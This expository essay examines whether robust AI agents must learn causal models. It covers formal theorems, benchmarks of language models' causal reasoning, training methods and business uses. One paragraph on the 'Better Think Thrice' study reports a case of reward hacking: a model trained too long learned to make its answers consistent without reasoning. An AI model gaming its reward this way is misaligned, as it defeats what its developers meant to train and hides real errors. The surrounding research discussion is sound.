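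The causal predictor's guarantee holds only if the mechanism that produces the outcome never changes and there is no hidden confounder. Even then, its error rate depends on the mix of cases, since some patients' outcomes are harder to predict than others. The third claim is broadly right, because training in one environment doesn't penalize a program for relying on a correlation that works there.

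Predicting an outcome from its causes gives the best worst-case performance if the outcome's mechanism is fixed, no hidden variable confounds it, and every other relation can change without limit. This is a reason to build causal structure into a system that will face such conditions. It does not show that every system that copes with new conditions has learned causes. Even a program that uses exactly the right features may only be able to predict from them, with no model of what would happen if someone intervened.

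## The case that capable agents learn causal models anyway

Fokoué's proof fails because a system can cope with some changes by relying on an effect instead of a cause, such as a laboratory test that responds to a disease. But the test stops predicting the disease well if the test itself changes, for example when a faulty machine reports every sample as negative. A system that must also cope with this change has to learn that the test result is an effect of the disease, because the fault leaves the disease as common as before only if that is true.

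Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent able to cope with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. An agent that gets good results despite all sorts of disturbances must know what directly affects those results. Disturbances can also affect the causes of those causes, so the agent must know about them too, and so on up the causal chain.

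### The setting and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with two extra nodes, one for the agent's decision D and one for its utility U. The agent observes some of the other variables, and its policy gives the probability of each decision for each thing it might observe. Its regret, δ, is how much worse the policy does than the best possible one:

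δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

The changes are called local interventions, and each replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a constant or swapping yes and no. Interventions can affect several variables at once, and a mixture applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. All of these are well defined whichever way the arrows in the diagram point, so the set-up doesn't assume causal knowledge.

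The agent knows which intervention has taken place but has to decide without experimenting or retraining. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment and has to assess them well from the first day. Knowing about the change makes the task easier, so an agent that hadn't been told about it would need to know at least as much.

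Two assumptions restrict the tasks. The first is that the decision affects utility only directly, without first changing anything else in the environment that matters for utility. Predicting a patient's recovery meets this condition because the prediction does not normally change the recovery, but the invented hospital's choice of treatment fails it because treatment affects recovery. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. If one policy were best whatever those probabilities were, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the world.

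### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 is about perfect agents. Write σ for an intervention, Σ for the set of all local interventions and their mixtures, and π\*(σ) for the best policy after σ. In almost all environments that satisfy the two assumptions,

the policies π\*(σ), for every σ in Σ, determine G and P

where G is the causal diagram and P the joint probability distribution of all the variables upstream of utility. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem, so there are exceptions, but they have probability zero. One exception is a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, in a task where only the average matters.

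Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention, its policies determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable v. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate diagram may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

Theorem 3 shows that, conversely, anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε can compute policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε, for this utility or any other that depends on the same variables. So an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under these changes.

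The result is somewhat circular, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must already have the answers to many questions about interventions. But those answers concern only which decision is best for one particular goal. Richens and Everitt prove that these answers almost always also determine how hidden variables further upstream affect one another, which is not obvious.

### Reading a causal diagram off an agent's guesses

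A small example shows how the proof works. An agent has to guess whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1, and scores 1 point if it is right. It sees nothing, but it knows which interventions have taken place. We want to find out from its guesses whether another variable, X, affects Y.

Start by setting X to 1. Suppose the agent guesses that Y is 1, which implies only that Y = 1 is at least as likely as Y = 0. To get an exact number, use a mixture: with probability m set Y to 0, and otherwise set X to 1 as before. The probability that Y is 1 is now (1 − m) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). As m increases, a guess of 1 becomes less attractive, and a perfect agent changes its guess when the two possibilities are equally likely. If it changes at m = 0.375, then

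(1 − 0.375) × P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

If we repeat the test with X set to 0 and the agent changes its guess at m = 1/6, then P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 / (5/6) = 0.6. Setting X to different values changes the probability of Y, so X causes Y.

The same method shows how often X = 1. With X left alone and do(Y=0) mixed in again, a change in the agent's guess at m = 2/7 gives P(Y=1) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. Since X is Y's only cause here, P(Y=1) must equal 0.6 + 0.2 × P(X=1), so P(X=1) is 0.5. The whole model can now be recovered from the agent's guesses, including the probability of X, which the agent neither observes nor gets points for. The general proof also works upstream, using the probabilities already recovered to find the next ones.

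An imperfect agent may change its guess slightly too early or too late. If it can lose up to 0.05 points per guess on average, the estimates could fall between 0.76 and 0.84 with X set to 1, and between 0.57 and 0.63 with X set to 0. These ranges don't overlap, so we can still infer the arrow from X to Y. But an agent that ignored X, and treated the probability as 0.7 in both tests, would never lose more than about 0.14 points per guess. If we allow that much regret, good performance in these tests no longer shows that the agent knows X affects Y.

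Richens and Everitt tested a version of this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, a causal arrow between them in a random direction, and random payoffs for a choice between two decisions. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any change, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the claim that fairly careless agents reveal causal structure, at least in tiny environments. But the researchers computed the agents' decisions from the true model, so the simulation is not evidence about what trained networks learn.

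The procedure also requires knowing the payoffs. If a correct guess of 1 earned two points instead of one, the agent would change its guess when the probability of Y = 1 fell to 1/3, and a change at m = 0.375 would imply a probability of 0.53, not 0.8. When a real AI system's goals are uncertain, the same behaviour could fit several combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

### New goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

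Many AI agents face new goals in a familiar environment more often than they face changes to the environment itself. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that agents need an internal model of their environment to reliably achieve a wide range of goals with several steps. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

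Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If it is good at this, its choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues design such choices so that the answers reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For an agent that achieves every goal of up to n steps at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

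√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, goals of 51 steps and a perfect agent, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, it rises only to 0.14. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.02, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as three times more likely than it is. This is a serious limitation if rare events cause the worst accidents. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have a model, since Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are.

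They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models recovered from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the goals got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. The worst-case condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, though the evidence comes from a very simple environment.

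The model that these agents must have is less causal than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose that pressing a button turns a red lamp on half the time, and that a green lamp ends up in the same state as the red one 90% of the time. The red lamp might control the green one, or the green one might control the red. To achieve any goal that involves pressing the button and getting certain lamps to light, an agent needs only the probabilities of the four possible combinations of lamp states, which are the same in both cases. Now suppose that someone wires the red lamp to stay on. The green lamp will light 90% of the time if the red one controls it, but only 50% of the time if it controls the red one. An agent that has to cope with the rewiring must therefore know which lamp controls the other.

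Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent's success at many new tasks is therefore evidence that it can predict the results of its own actions, but weaker evidence that it would know what to do if someone else altered the mechanisms around it.

### Weaker assumptions

The 2024 theorem does not cover tasks in which an agent's decisions change its environment, and most of what people want agents to do is of this kind. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion also holds for these tasks. Its example is a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. The hospital's choice of treatment also changes the environment. The result removes the restriction on tasks, but its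 method for recovering the causal model still starts from optimal policies, which is a demanding assumption about the agent.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see the full state of their environment. Randomising its choices therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. The paper also shows that the result holds for agents with a narrower range of abilities.

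Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on regret in every task with a limit on average regret. In his basic test, the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a certain state more than k times in n attempts, then makes the attempts. If the better bet wins 80% of the time and the agent picks the worse one 10% of the time, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate. An agent with low average regret can't often pick the worse bet when the other is clearly more likely to win, so its bets across all values of k reveal the approximate probability that the action leads to that state.

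Nayebi's result is more relevant to real agents because average regret is much easier to measure than worst-case regret, but the result also guarantees less. An agent that performs perfectly on 99% of the tasks and fails completely on the rest has an average regret of 1%, and the failures could all involve the same unusual change. What the agent must know also depends on which tasks are in the average, because it doesn't have to learn distinctions that no task tests.

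Nayebi also proves that even perfect performance on his tests does not generally determine counterfactuals. This fits the earlier two-coin example, and Richens and Everitt's theorem likewise covers only interventions. So even a very robust agent may be unable to judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently in a past case.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which environment it is in, and studies agents that must work this out from experience. For example, a robot might reach identical junctions in two buildings, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. If it does well in both, its memory at the junction must usually differ between them. Suppose the robot always passes the junction, a wrong turn reduces value by one unit, and discounting of future rewards is negligible.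 If its overall performance is within 0.1 units of the best possible in both buildings, the paper's bound implies that the two distributions of memory states differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

But a memory that records only "left" or "right" would satisfy this bound without containing a model of either building. Yamin and colleagues therefore need a further condition to recover a model. If the memory also contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of simple one-step goals, it can be used to reconstruct approximately what each action does. Success at a fixed set of tasks doesn't by itself guarantee that the memory contains this information.

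### From the theorems to real systems

The 2024 theorem is hard to apply mainly because of its premise. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, setting it to yes, setting it to no, and swapping the two. Twenty such variables allow 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, not counting mixtures. The proof needs only some of these, but they must include changes to every variable upstream of utility, even those that nobody can observe. No test of a real AI system comes close to this, and it is doubtful that any agent, human or artificial, would pass such a test outside a narrow domain.

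Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They show that agents that can carry out a limited set of instructions, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, must have a partial model that predicts the results of the relevant actions. Partial knowledge seems the more realistic picture. A system that works well in many conditions probably has some causal knowledge about what varied between them, but good performance gives no assurance about what stayed the same. This picture also fits Nastl and Hardt's results, since the places they compared differed far less than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

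Another problem is what it means for an agent to "have" a model. Richens and Everitt claim that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone who knew the policy completely could work out the model from it. The guessing agent could pass the two tests on X with a table of two entries: it changes its guess at m = 0.375 when X is 1, and at m = 1/6 when X is 0. We can calculate from this table that X raises the probability of Y from 0.6 to 0.8. But the agent doesn't have to do this calculation or store the result, and if someone changed the payoffs, it might be unable to find the new switching points. Richens and colleagues make the same qualification about their 2025 theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it.

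Such a table would be impossibly large for a realistic environment, so a network that performs well presumably uses a more compact method. A causal model is an obvious candidate, but the theorems do not establish that the network uses one. Showing that it does requires evidence from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that training a network to predict can produce a model that the network uses, although Othello is far simpler than most real environments and has fixed rules.

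A system can also know more than its behaviour shows. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model may still perform badly because it plans badly, and their procedure might then fail to recover the model. Failure under changed conditions is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks causal knowledge.

The theorems also assume that a robust agent already exists and derive what it must have learned, so they don't show how to train one. If an agent's training data fit several causal models that call for different decisions, no training method can guarantee low regret in all of them without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that learns to predict Y from X using only passive observations of both. To predict well after any change to either variable, it would have to learn which one causes the other, and the observations alone generally cannot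 determine that. Examples of X from the changed environment could help, even without the corresponding values of Y, because a change to Y alters the distribution of X only if Y affects X.

Both sides of the larger dispute can use the theorem. Pearl's side can argue that it proves causal knowledge is necessary, so developers who want robust systems should supply it. The other side can reply that if general training does produce robust systems, those systems will already have this knowledge without anyone building it in. The theorem does not settle the dispute because it does not establish whether ordinary training data contain enough information about interventions.

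### Learning from other people's interventions

As Bengio suggested to Pearl, a learner could get causal information from other people's interventions as well as its own. If the invented hospital ran a randomised trial and published the results, a reader would learn the treatment's effect without treating anyone. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained in 2025 also learned from records of randomly chosen actions.

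*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that a system trained only on records could learn a strategy for finding out what causes what, and then use it once it can act. For example, the records might show people testing switches one at a time to see which controls a lamp. A system that learned this method could apply it to new switches and lamps. It would not need to know an environment's causal structure in advance, because it could run its own experiments there. According to the paper, this is possible in various settings, particularly when the training data include explanations, which are common in the text used to train language models.

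The paper acknowledges that its experiments relied on simplifying assumptions, and it leaves open whether the approach would work in practice without them. It also acknowledges that learning by acting can be much more effective than learning from records, and that confounding is still a problem for passive learners.

Confounding matters here because a record of an action is not necessarily a record of an experiment. The hospital's ordinary files also record interventions, because a doctor decided to treat each treated patient, but without information about severity they make the treatment look harmful. The internet contains many reports of both experiments and ordinary decisions like these, often without enough detail to tell them apart. More text of the same sort would not necessarily help.

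The 2023 paper predicted that language models would develop more robust causal strategies if developers also trained them actively. Developers have since made this standard, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, in which the model acts and then sees what happens. Models trained this way do intervene, which weakens the objection that language models only ever observe. But they can make only the interventions that the training environment allows. A model that edits and runs thousands of programs can learn what its edits do, but it gets no new information about whether a drug works. For that, it still depends on how well other people designed and reported their experiments.

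## How well current language models reason about cause and effect

Language models are trained on text that describes other people's interventions, and newer ones also act and observe the results during training. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much models learn about causes this way. That year, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT models scored well on causal tasks. *Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality but Are Not Causal*, by Zečević and colleagues, argued that the models only repeat causal claims from their training text. Such a model can state that smoking causes cancer because many people have written it, but cannot work out the effect of anything new.

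Part of the early evidence was weak. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that Kıcıman and colleagues' counterfactual test was simple, since each item typically gave one event and asked what would have happened without it. Zhao and colleagues also describe another 2023 study, in which GPT models tended to claim causal links between events that had none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely say that two events are unrelated, so a model that only repeats patterns in text would make this mistake.

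Testing whether a language model understands cause and effect or only repeats causal statements requires a system that nobody has written about. One example is a machine with three dials whose effects were assigned at random. A model that only repeats causal statements could only guess what each dial does, but a model that understands experiments could turn them one at a time. A tester could also tell the model exactly how the machine works and ask what a new setting would do. This requires reasoning from a known mechanism, which is a different skill from discovering an unknown one. Knowing that smoking causes cancer requires neither skill. Many benchmarks mix recall, inference and discovery, so their scores are hard to interpret without looking at the tasks.

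### Familiar wording and familiar facts

A model may answer a new question by copying the answer to an old one with similar wording. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests for this with pairs of similarly worded questions that have opposite answers. For example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. A model should answer no when asked whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, but yes when asked whether the monsoon causes both. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will get every test question wrong.

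The only model tested was Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small by current standards. Before training, it correctly answered 53% of the questions about common causes, 61% about causal chains and 63% about common effects, where guessing would get 50%. Training on the answers alone hardly changed these scores. When the training examples also included the reasoning behind each answer, the scores rose to 89%, 69% and 86% respectively.

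Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the low scores to reliance on wording. But a model that had only learned to copy would have scored close to zero after training on the answers. This one scored about the same as before, so it seems to have learned very little from the training. The questions also don't include a causal diagram, so the model must already know what monsoons do. In any case, a model this small is poor evidence about the limits of current models.

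Recall is just as hard to rule out in tests of statistical judgement. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, presents a benchmark on statistical pitfalls in causal inference. In the title's example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. The example is so common in teaching that a model could identify hot weather as the confounder from memory and still miss a confounder in unfamiliar data.

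### Working through a known mechanism

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, avoid familiar facts by asking about short computer programs that they generated for the test. One of their programs takes a number x, draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8, and follows three rules:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
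- If x is 15 or less, return r − x.

Suppose the program ran with x = 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned in the same run if x had been 20? The solution takes the same three steps as the earlier two-coin example:

1. Abduction: x was 10, so the third rule applied. Since r − 10 = −4, r must have been 6.
2. Action: change x to 20 and keep r at 6.
3. Prediction: the second rule now applies, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120.

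A model that skipped the first step and picked some other hidden value, such as 2, would answer 22.

Each question also has an easier version, which reveals that r is 6 and asks what the program returns when x is 20. The answer is still 120, but the model doesn't have to infer anything about the past run. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much trouble it has with abduction.

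Some programs return only the remainder after a division, so several hidden values can fit the observed result. If the program above returned the remainder after dividing by 4, the first run would have returned 0. Both r = 6 and r = 2 fit this, the latter because 2 − 10 = −8, which is divisible by 4. With x = 20, r = 6 gives 120 and r = 2 gives 22, so the complete answer is both remainders, 0 and 2.

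For models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the first half of 2025, accuracy fell by 25–40% from the easier version to the counterfactual one. Vashishtha and colleagues found that models consistently made mistakes at the abduction step. Some of the drop may come from the extra work of checking every possible hidden value, since the stricter of their two scoring methods gives no credit for an incomplete set of answers.

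More recently, *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. GPT-5.5 read the code for a complete structural causal model with up to ten variables and answered questions about interventions and counterfactuals. It got 45% right when the variables had meaningless four-letter names and 61% when the names were medical terms.

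GPT-5.5 can't rely much on recall when the names are meaningless, and guessing would rarely work because a correct answer must give the value of every variable in the system. Its 45% score is therefore good evidence that it can draw causal inferences from a mechanism it has never seen. It may do better on the medical problems because the terms are familiar, or because those problems are easier. Either way, it often failed even when given all the necessary information. But a short program could solve these problems by trying each possible hidden setting and running the code, and current models can write such programs. Mistakes in working through the code step by step don't necessarily show that a model misunderstood the question.

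### Designing studies and imagining other histories

People who study real policies rarely know the mechanism in advance, so they look for a comparison that could reveal the effect. For example, they might compare the change in a region that cut taxes with the change in a similar region that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 published social-science studies to test whether models can design such comparisons. The model reads about the policy, proposes a method, the variables and the groups to compare, and gets points for agreeing with the published study. To limit memorised answers, the main test uses only the 74 papers published in 2025, although models may have seen earlier drafts, which economists often circulate long before publication.

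Of the twelve models, all from 2025, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, but scored only 49% on choosing the method. The best model there, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 54%. Since 42 of the 74 papers used difference-in-differences, a program that always named that method would have matched 57% of them. The comparison is rough because the scoring allows partial credit, but it suggests that the models were poor at identifying the method the researchers had used.

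A model loses points for choosing a different design from the published paper, even though there may be several sound ways to study the same policy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad design. The scores also depend on how one uses the model. Shi and colleagues built a system that gave copies of the same model separate jobs, such as choosing the method, running it on simulated data and criticising the result. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665 without changing the model.

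Other questions have no published answer to compare with. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent models on 220 open-ended what-if questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A separate model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into causal links, checks whether the answer's text supports them, and grades the whole answer against criteria written for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. Common faults were gaps in the causal explanation and drifting away from the imagined premise.

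The test mostly measures how fully a model explains an imagined scenario, so it can't distinguish a model that reasons from one that repeats text from its training. A score of 65 does not mean that 65% of the answers were right. The check on causal links grades whether an answer states a connection clearly, not whether the connection is true, so a correct but brief explanation can lose points. The grader also comes from the same family as the winning model, which may have helped that model. The questions came from public sites such as Quora, so the models may have been trained on discussions of them.

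### Finding causes by experiment

In most of these tests, the model doesn't have to find any evidence itself. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the machine with three dials. Its main test simulates a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The model can take measurements, change any of about 25 controls and analyse the data with code. It can run at most 15 experiments before it must recommend a fix and explain what went wrong.

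The controls have realistic names but random causal roles, so knowledge of real greenhouses is unreliable and could mislead a human expert too. In some of the simulated systems, the measurements also make a helpful control look harmful, as happened with the treatment in the invented hospital. Chen and colleagues accept a solution only if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix they could find and includes a mostly correct account of the causes.

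A second test asks more specific questions. For example, the model may have to list all the causes of a variable, or choose a treatment that helps one outcome without harming another. It can still run experiments, but has only four turns. Chen and colleagues ran this test in three ways, with different tools and instructions:

| Model | Accepted solutions in the repair test | Correct answers to specific questions, lowest and highest of three set-ups |
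|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 41–77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 47–77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 83–94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 86–91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 79–90% |

Models rank in nearly the opposite order on answering causal questions and on repairing failing systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at answering a causal question that someone has posed, but it almost never repairs a failing system. GPT-6 Astra is the best at repairs, but in one set-up it answered the specific questions only about as well as it answered a similar set without any data. Causal reasoning is evidently not a single ability that one score can measure.

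Chen and colleagues also traced where the repairs went wrong. The two GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered in over 90% of their attempts, but they went on only about half the time to try a combination and dose that worked. When a model ran a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, but across all models only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the causes. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each accounted for part of the loss.

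If we count only whether the fix worked, GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models available in October 2026, succeeded in 53% of the systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them did about as well, succeeding in 51%. Choosing controls and doses at random succeeded in 13%.

The script had an advantage because it kept all its data in memory. The models saw only their latest result and their own notes, and had to use code to see earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its rate of accepted solutions rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 13 points. With only 54 systems in this comparison, chance also affects the rates. GPT-6.1 Sol's was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems.

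*ACED*, *InterveneBench* and *The Illusion of What If* include no human scores in their main results, so it is unclear whether the models do worse than trained people would under the same limits. This is particularly unclear for *ACED*, where a person would also have to ignore what they know about greenhouses.

### Training the ability

If models are weak at causal inference because clear examples are scarce, developers could generate more with simulators, as Robertson and colleagues did for Do-PFN.

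Vashishtha and colleagues used their programs to compare two ways of training small Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved by about 40% on programs like those in training, but got worse on programs with unfamiliar structures, such as loops. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, became 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on unfamiliar code. They also improved on counterfactual maths problems in ordinary language, though they had trained only on code. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models a method they could use elsewhere, while imitation mostly taught them to handle one type of program.

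Astorga and colleagues trained a language model on causal systems of increasing size. They had language models build the simulator for each system one variable at a time, because writing a large system all at once failed more often. The model being trained then attempted questions about each system and was trained further only on the solutions that led to correct answers. This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning but relies on the same kind of automatic check. Moving gradually from two variables to eight worked better than training on the same number of questions about only easy or only hard systems.

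| Model | Systems with meaningless names | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

Training only on systems with meaningless names raised the model's score by about 24 points on new systems of that kind and by about 13 on medical ones, so roughly half the gain carried over. The model also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language and on causal problems from other researchers. With 3 billion parameters, it nearly matches GPT-5.5 on one test but trails it by much more on medical systems, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the training problems. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from ones written by GPT-5, so a stronger model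 may not be necessary to produce the examples.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to check a model's reasoning without using correct answers. In its method, double counterfactual consistency, a model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, twelve apples at $2 each cost $24. At $3 each they would cost $36, and with the price back at $2 the total should be $24 again. A mismatch between the first and third answers shows that the model made a mistake somewhere.

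This check can be used to reject inconsistent answers or as a reward in training. Lin and colleagues tested both uses on open models much smaller than the leading systems. Both substantially improved most models' results on school maths problems with an added condition or irrelevant information, but brought little or no gain on the original problems. On altered programming problems, Llama models improved and others got worse. The models trained with the reward had seen the test questions during training, though not the answers, so their gains do not show that the skill carries over to new tasks.

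The check also passes answers that are consistently wrong. Because the model has access to its first answer when it writes the third, it may learn to make them match without doing the reasoning. Lin and colleagues observed this when they trained a model for too long. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on the reward measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

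### What this means for the two views

The best current models appear to do more than repeat causal statements. GPT-5.5 could not have read how variables with meaningless names affect one another, and GPT-6 Astra could not have read which greenhouse control would matter in a random simulation. It is still plausible that models have only learned general routines from text, such as testing one thing at a time, and lack a broad causal model of the world. Astra's near tie with a simple script is consistent with this. But a system that applies such a routine to an unfamiliar machine does learn what causes what in that machine, so for practical purposes it does much more than repeat what it has read.

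These results suggest that general training produces some causal competence, but they don't show that it produces enough. The models succeed on some tasks and fail on others that seem closely related, so they fall far short of the consistent performance under change that Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes. People who want to build in causal structure can point to the gains from simulated examples. But those gains came from ordinary networks with different training data, as with Do-PFN, and a developer could add the same examples to general training. The practical disagreement may therefore be about how many such examples a model needs, and whether the largest models would benefit as the small ones did.

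A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Better access to earlier results, more experiments and dividing the work all raised scores without any change to the models. It is also impossible to tell from a high score alone how a model got its answers. Repeated failures of one kind are more informative than a low average. The best candidate for such a pattern is that every model did badly on systems with two independent causes. But the simple script could not fix those systems either, so it is not yet clear whether the models lack some causal understanding or whether 15 experiments are too few.

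## When commercial demand would favour causal systems

Training on simulated examples can improve a language model's causal reasoning, but companies have little reason to invest in this training unless customers will pay for better answers to causal questions. Many business uses of machine learning don't need such answers. A shop deciding how many umbrellas to stock needs only a good rain forecast, because ordering umbrellas does not change the weather.

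Five conditions make a buyer more likely to pay for causal learning:

- The buyer's decision changes the outcome that the buyer wants to predict.
- Experiments are costly, slow or unethical.
- Conditions shift often, so patterns in old data stop holding.
- Mistakes carry legal liability, or the buyer must explain decisions to a regulator.
- General-purpose models with ordinary statistical tools are not good enough.

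A buyer needs a causal answer when their decision affects the outcome, though a cheap experiment or an ordinary tool may provide it. Otherwise, a good predictor is usually enough. Shifting conditions and liability make wrong answers more expensive, although liability can also push buyers towards older methods that regulators and courts already accept.

### Predicting who will leave and knowing whom to call

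Darko Matovski, who runs the London company causaLens, described a typical customer in an interview with Albergotti (2023), in *The next artificial intelligence frontier*. An asset manager had been trying to predict which clients would leave. causaLens looked at what the manager could do about it, and found that some clients were "sleeping dogs", who became more likely to leave if someone called them. Some invented figures show why prediction alone would not help:

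| Clients | Leave if nobody calls | Leave if someone calls | Result of calling 1,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 60% | No change |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | 100 fewer leave |
| Group C | 10% | 25% | 150 more leave |

A program that perfectly estimated every client's risk of leaving would direct the first calls to group A, where they would achieve nothing. The manager should call only group B. Matovski said that causaLens had helped the asset manager save $240 million, but did not explain how the company arrived at that figure.

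Another of his examples shows how such an analysis can go wrong. At a telecoms company, customers who used the service more were more likely to cancel. causaLens found that the company gave promotional credits to customers who seemed about to leave, and Matovski concluded that the credits weren't working, but the pattern alone doesn't show that. Credits that go to the customers most likely to leave could look useless even if they help, just as the invented hospital's treatment looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. causaLens may have adjusted for this, but a buyer would need to ask.

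### Three possible buyers

| Condition | Drug development | Pricing at an online retailer | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments are costly, slow or unethical | Yes | No, for most prices | Often, since a bad setting can damage equipment |
| Conditions shift often | Partly: patients vary, but biology changes slowly | Yes, with seasons and competitors | Yes, with wear and raw materials |
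| Liability or a regulator | Yes | Rarely | Yes, where failures can hurt people |
| General tools fall short | Probably, for choosing what to test | Mostly not | Sometimes, but engineers may already have a physical model |

Drug development comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Regulators generally require randomised trials before they approve a new drug, so causal software can't replace the trial, but it could help a company choose which drugs to test. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, so the company spends $1 billion on trials for each success. If better causal analysis raised the success rate to one in eight, the company would spend $800 million. That saving of $200 million per successful drug would justify a large payment for the software, even if the regulator never looked at it. Matovski forecast that causal methods could ultimately halve the cost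 of a clinical trial.

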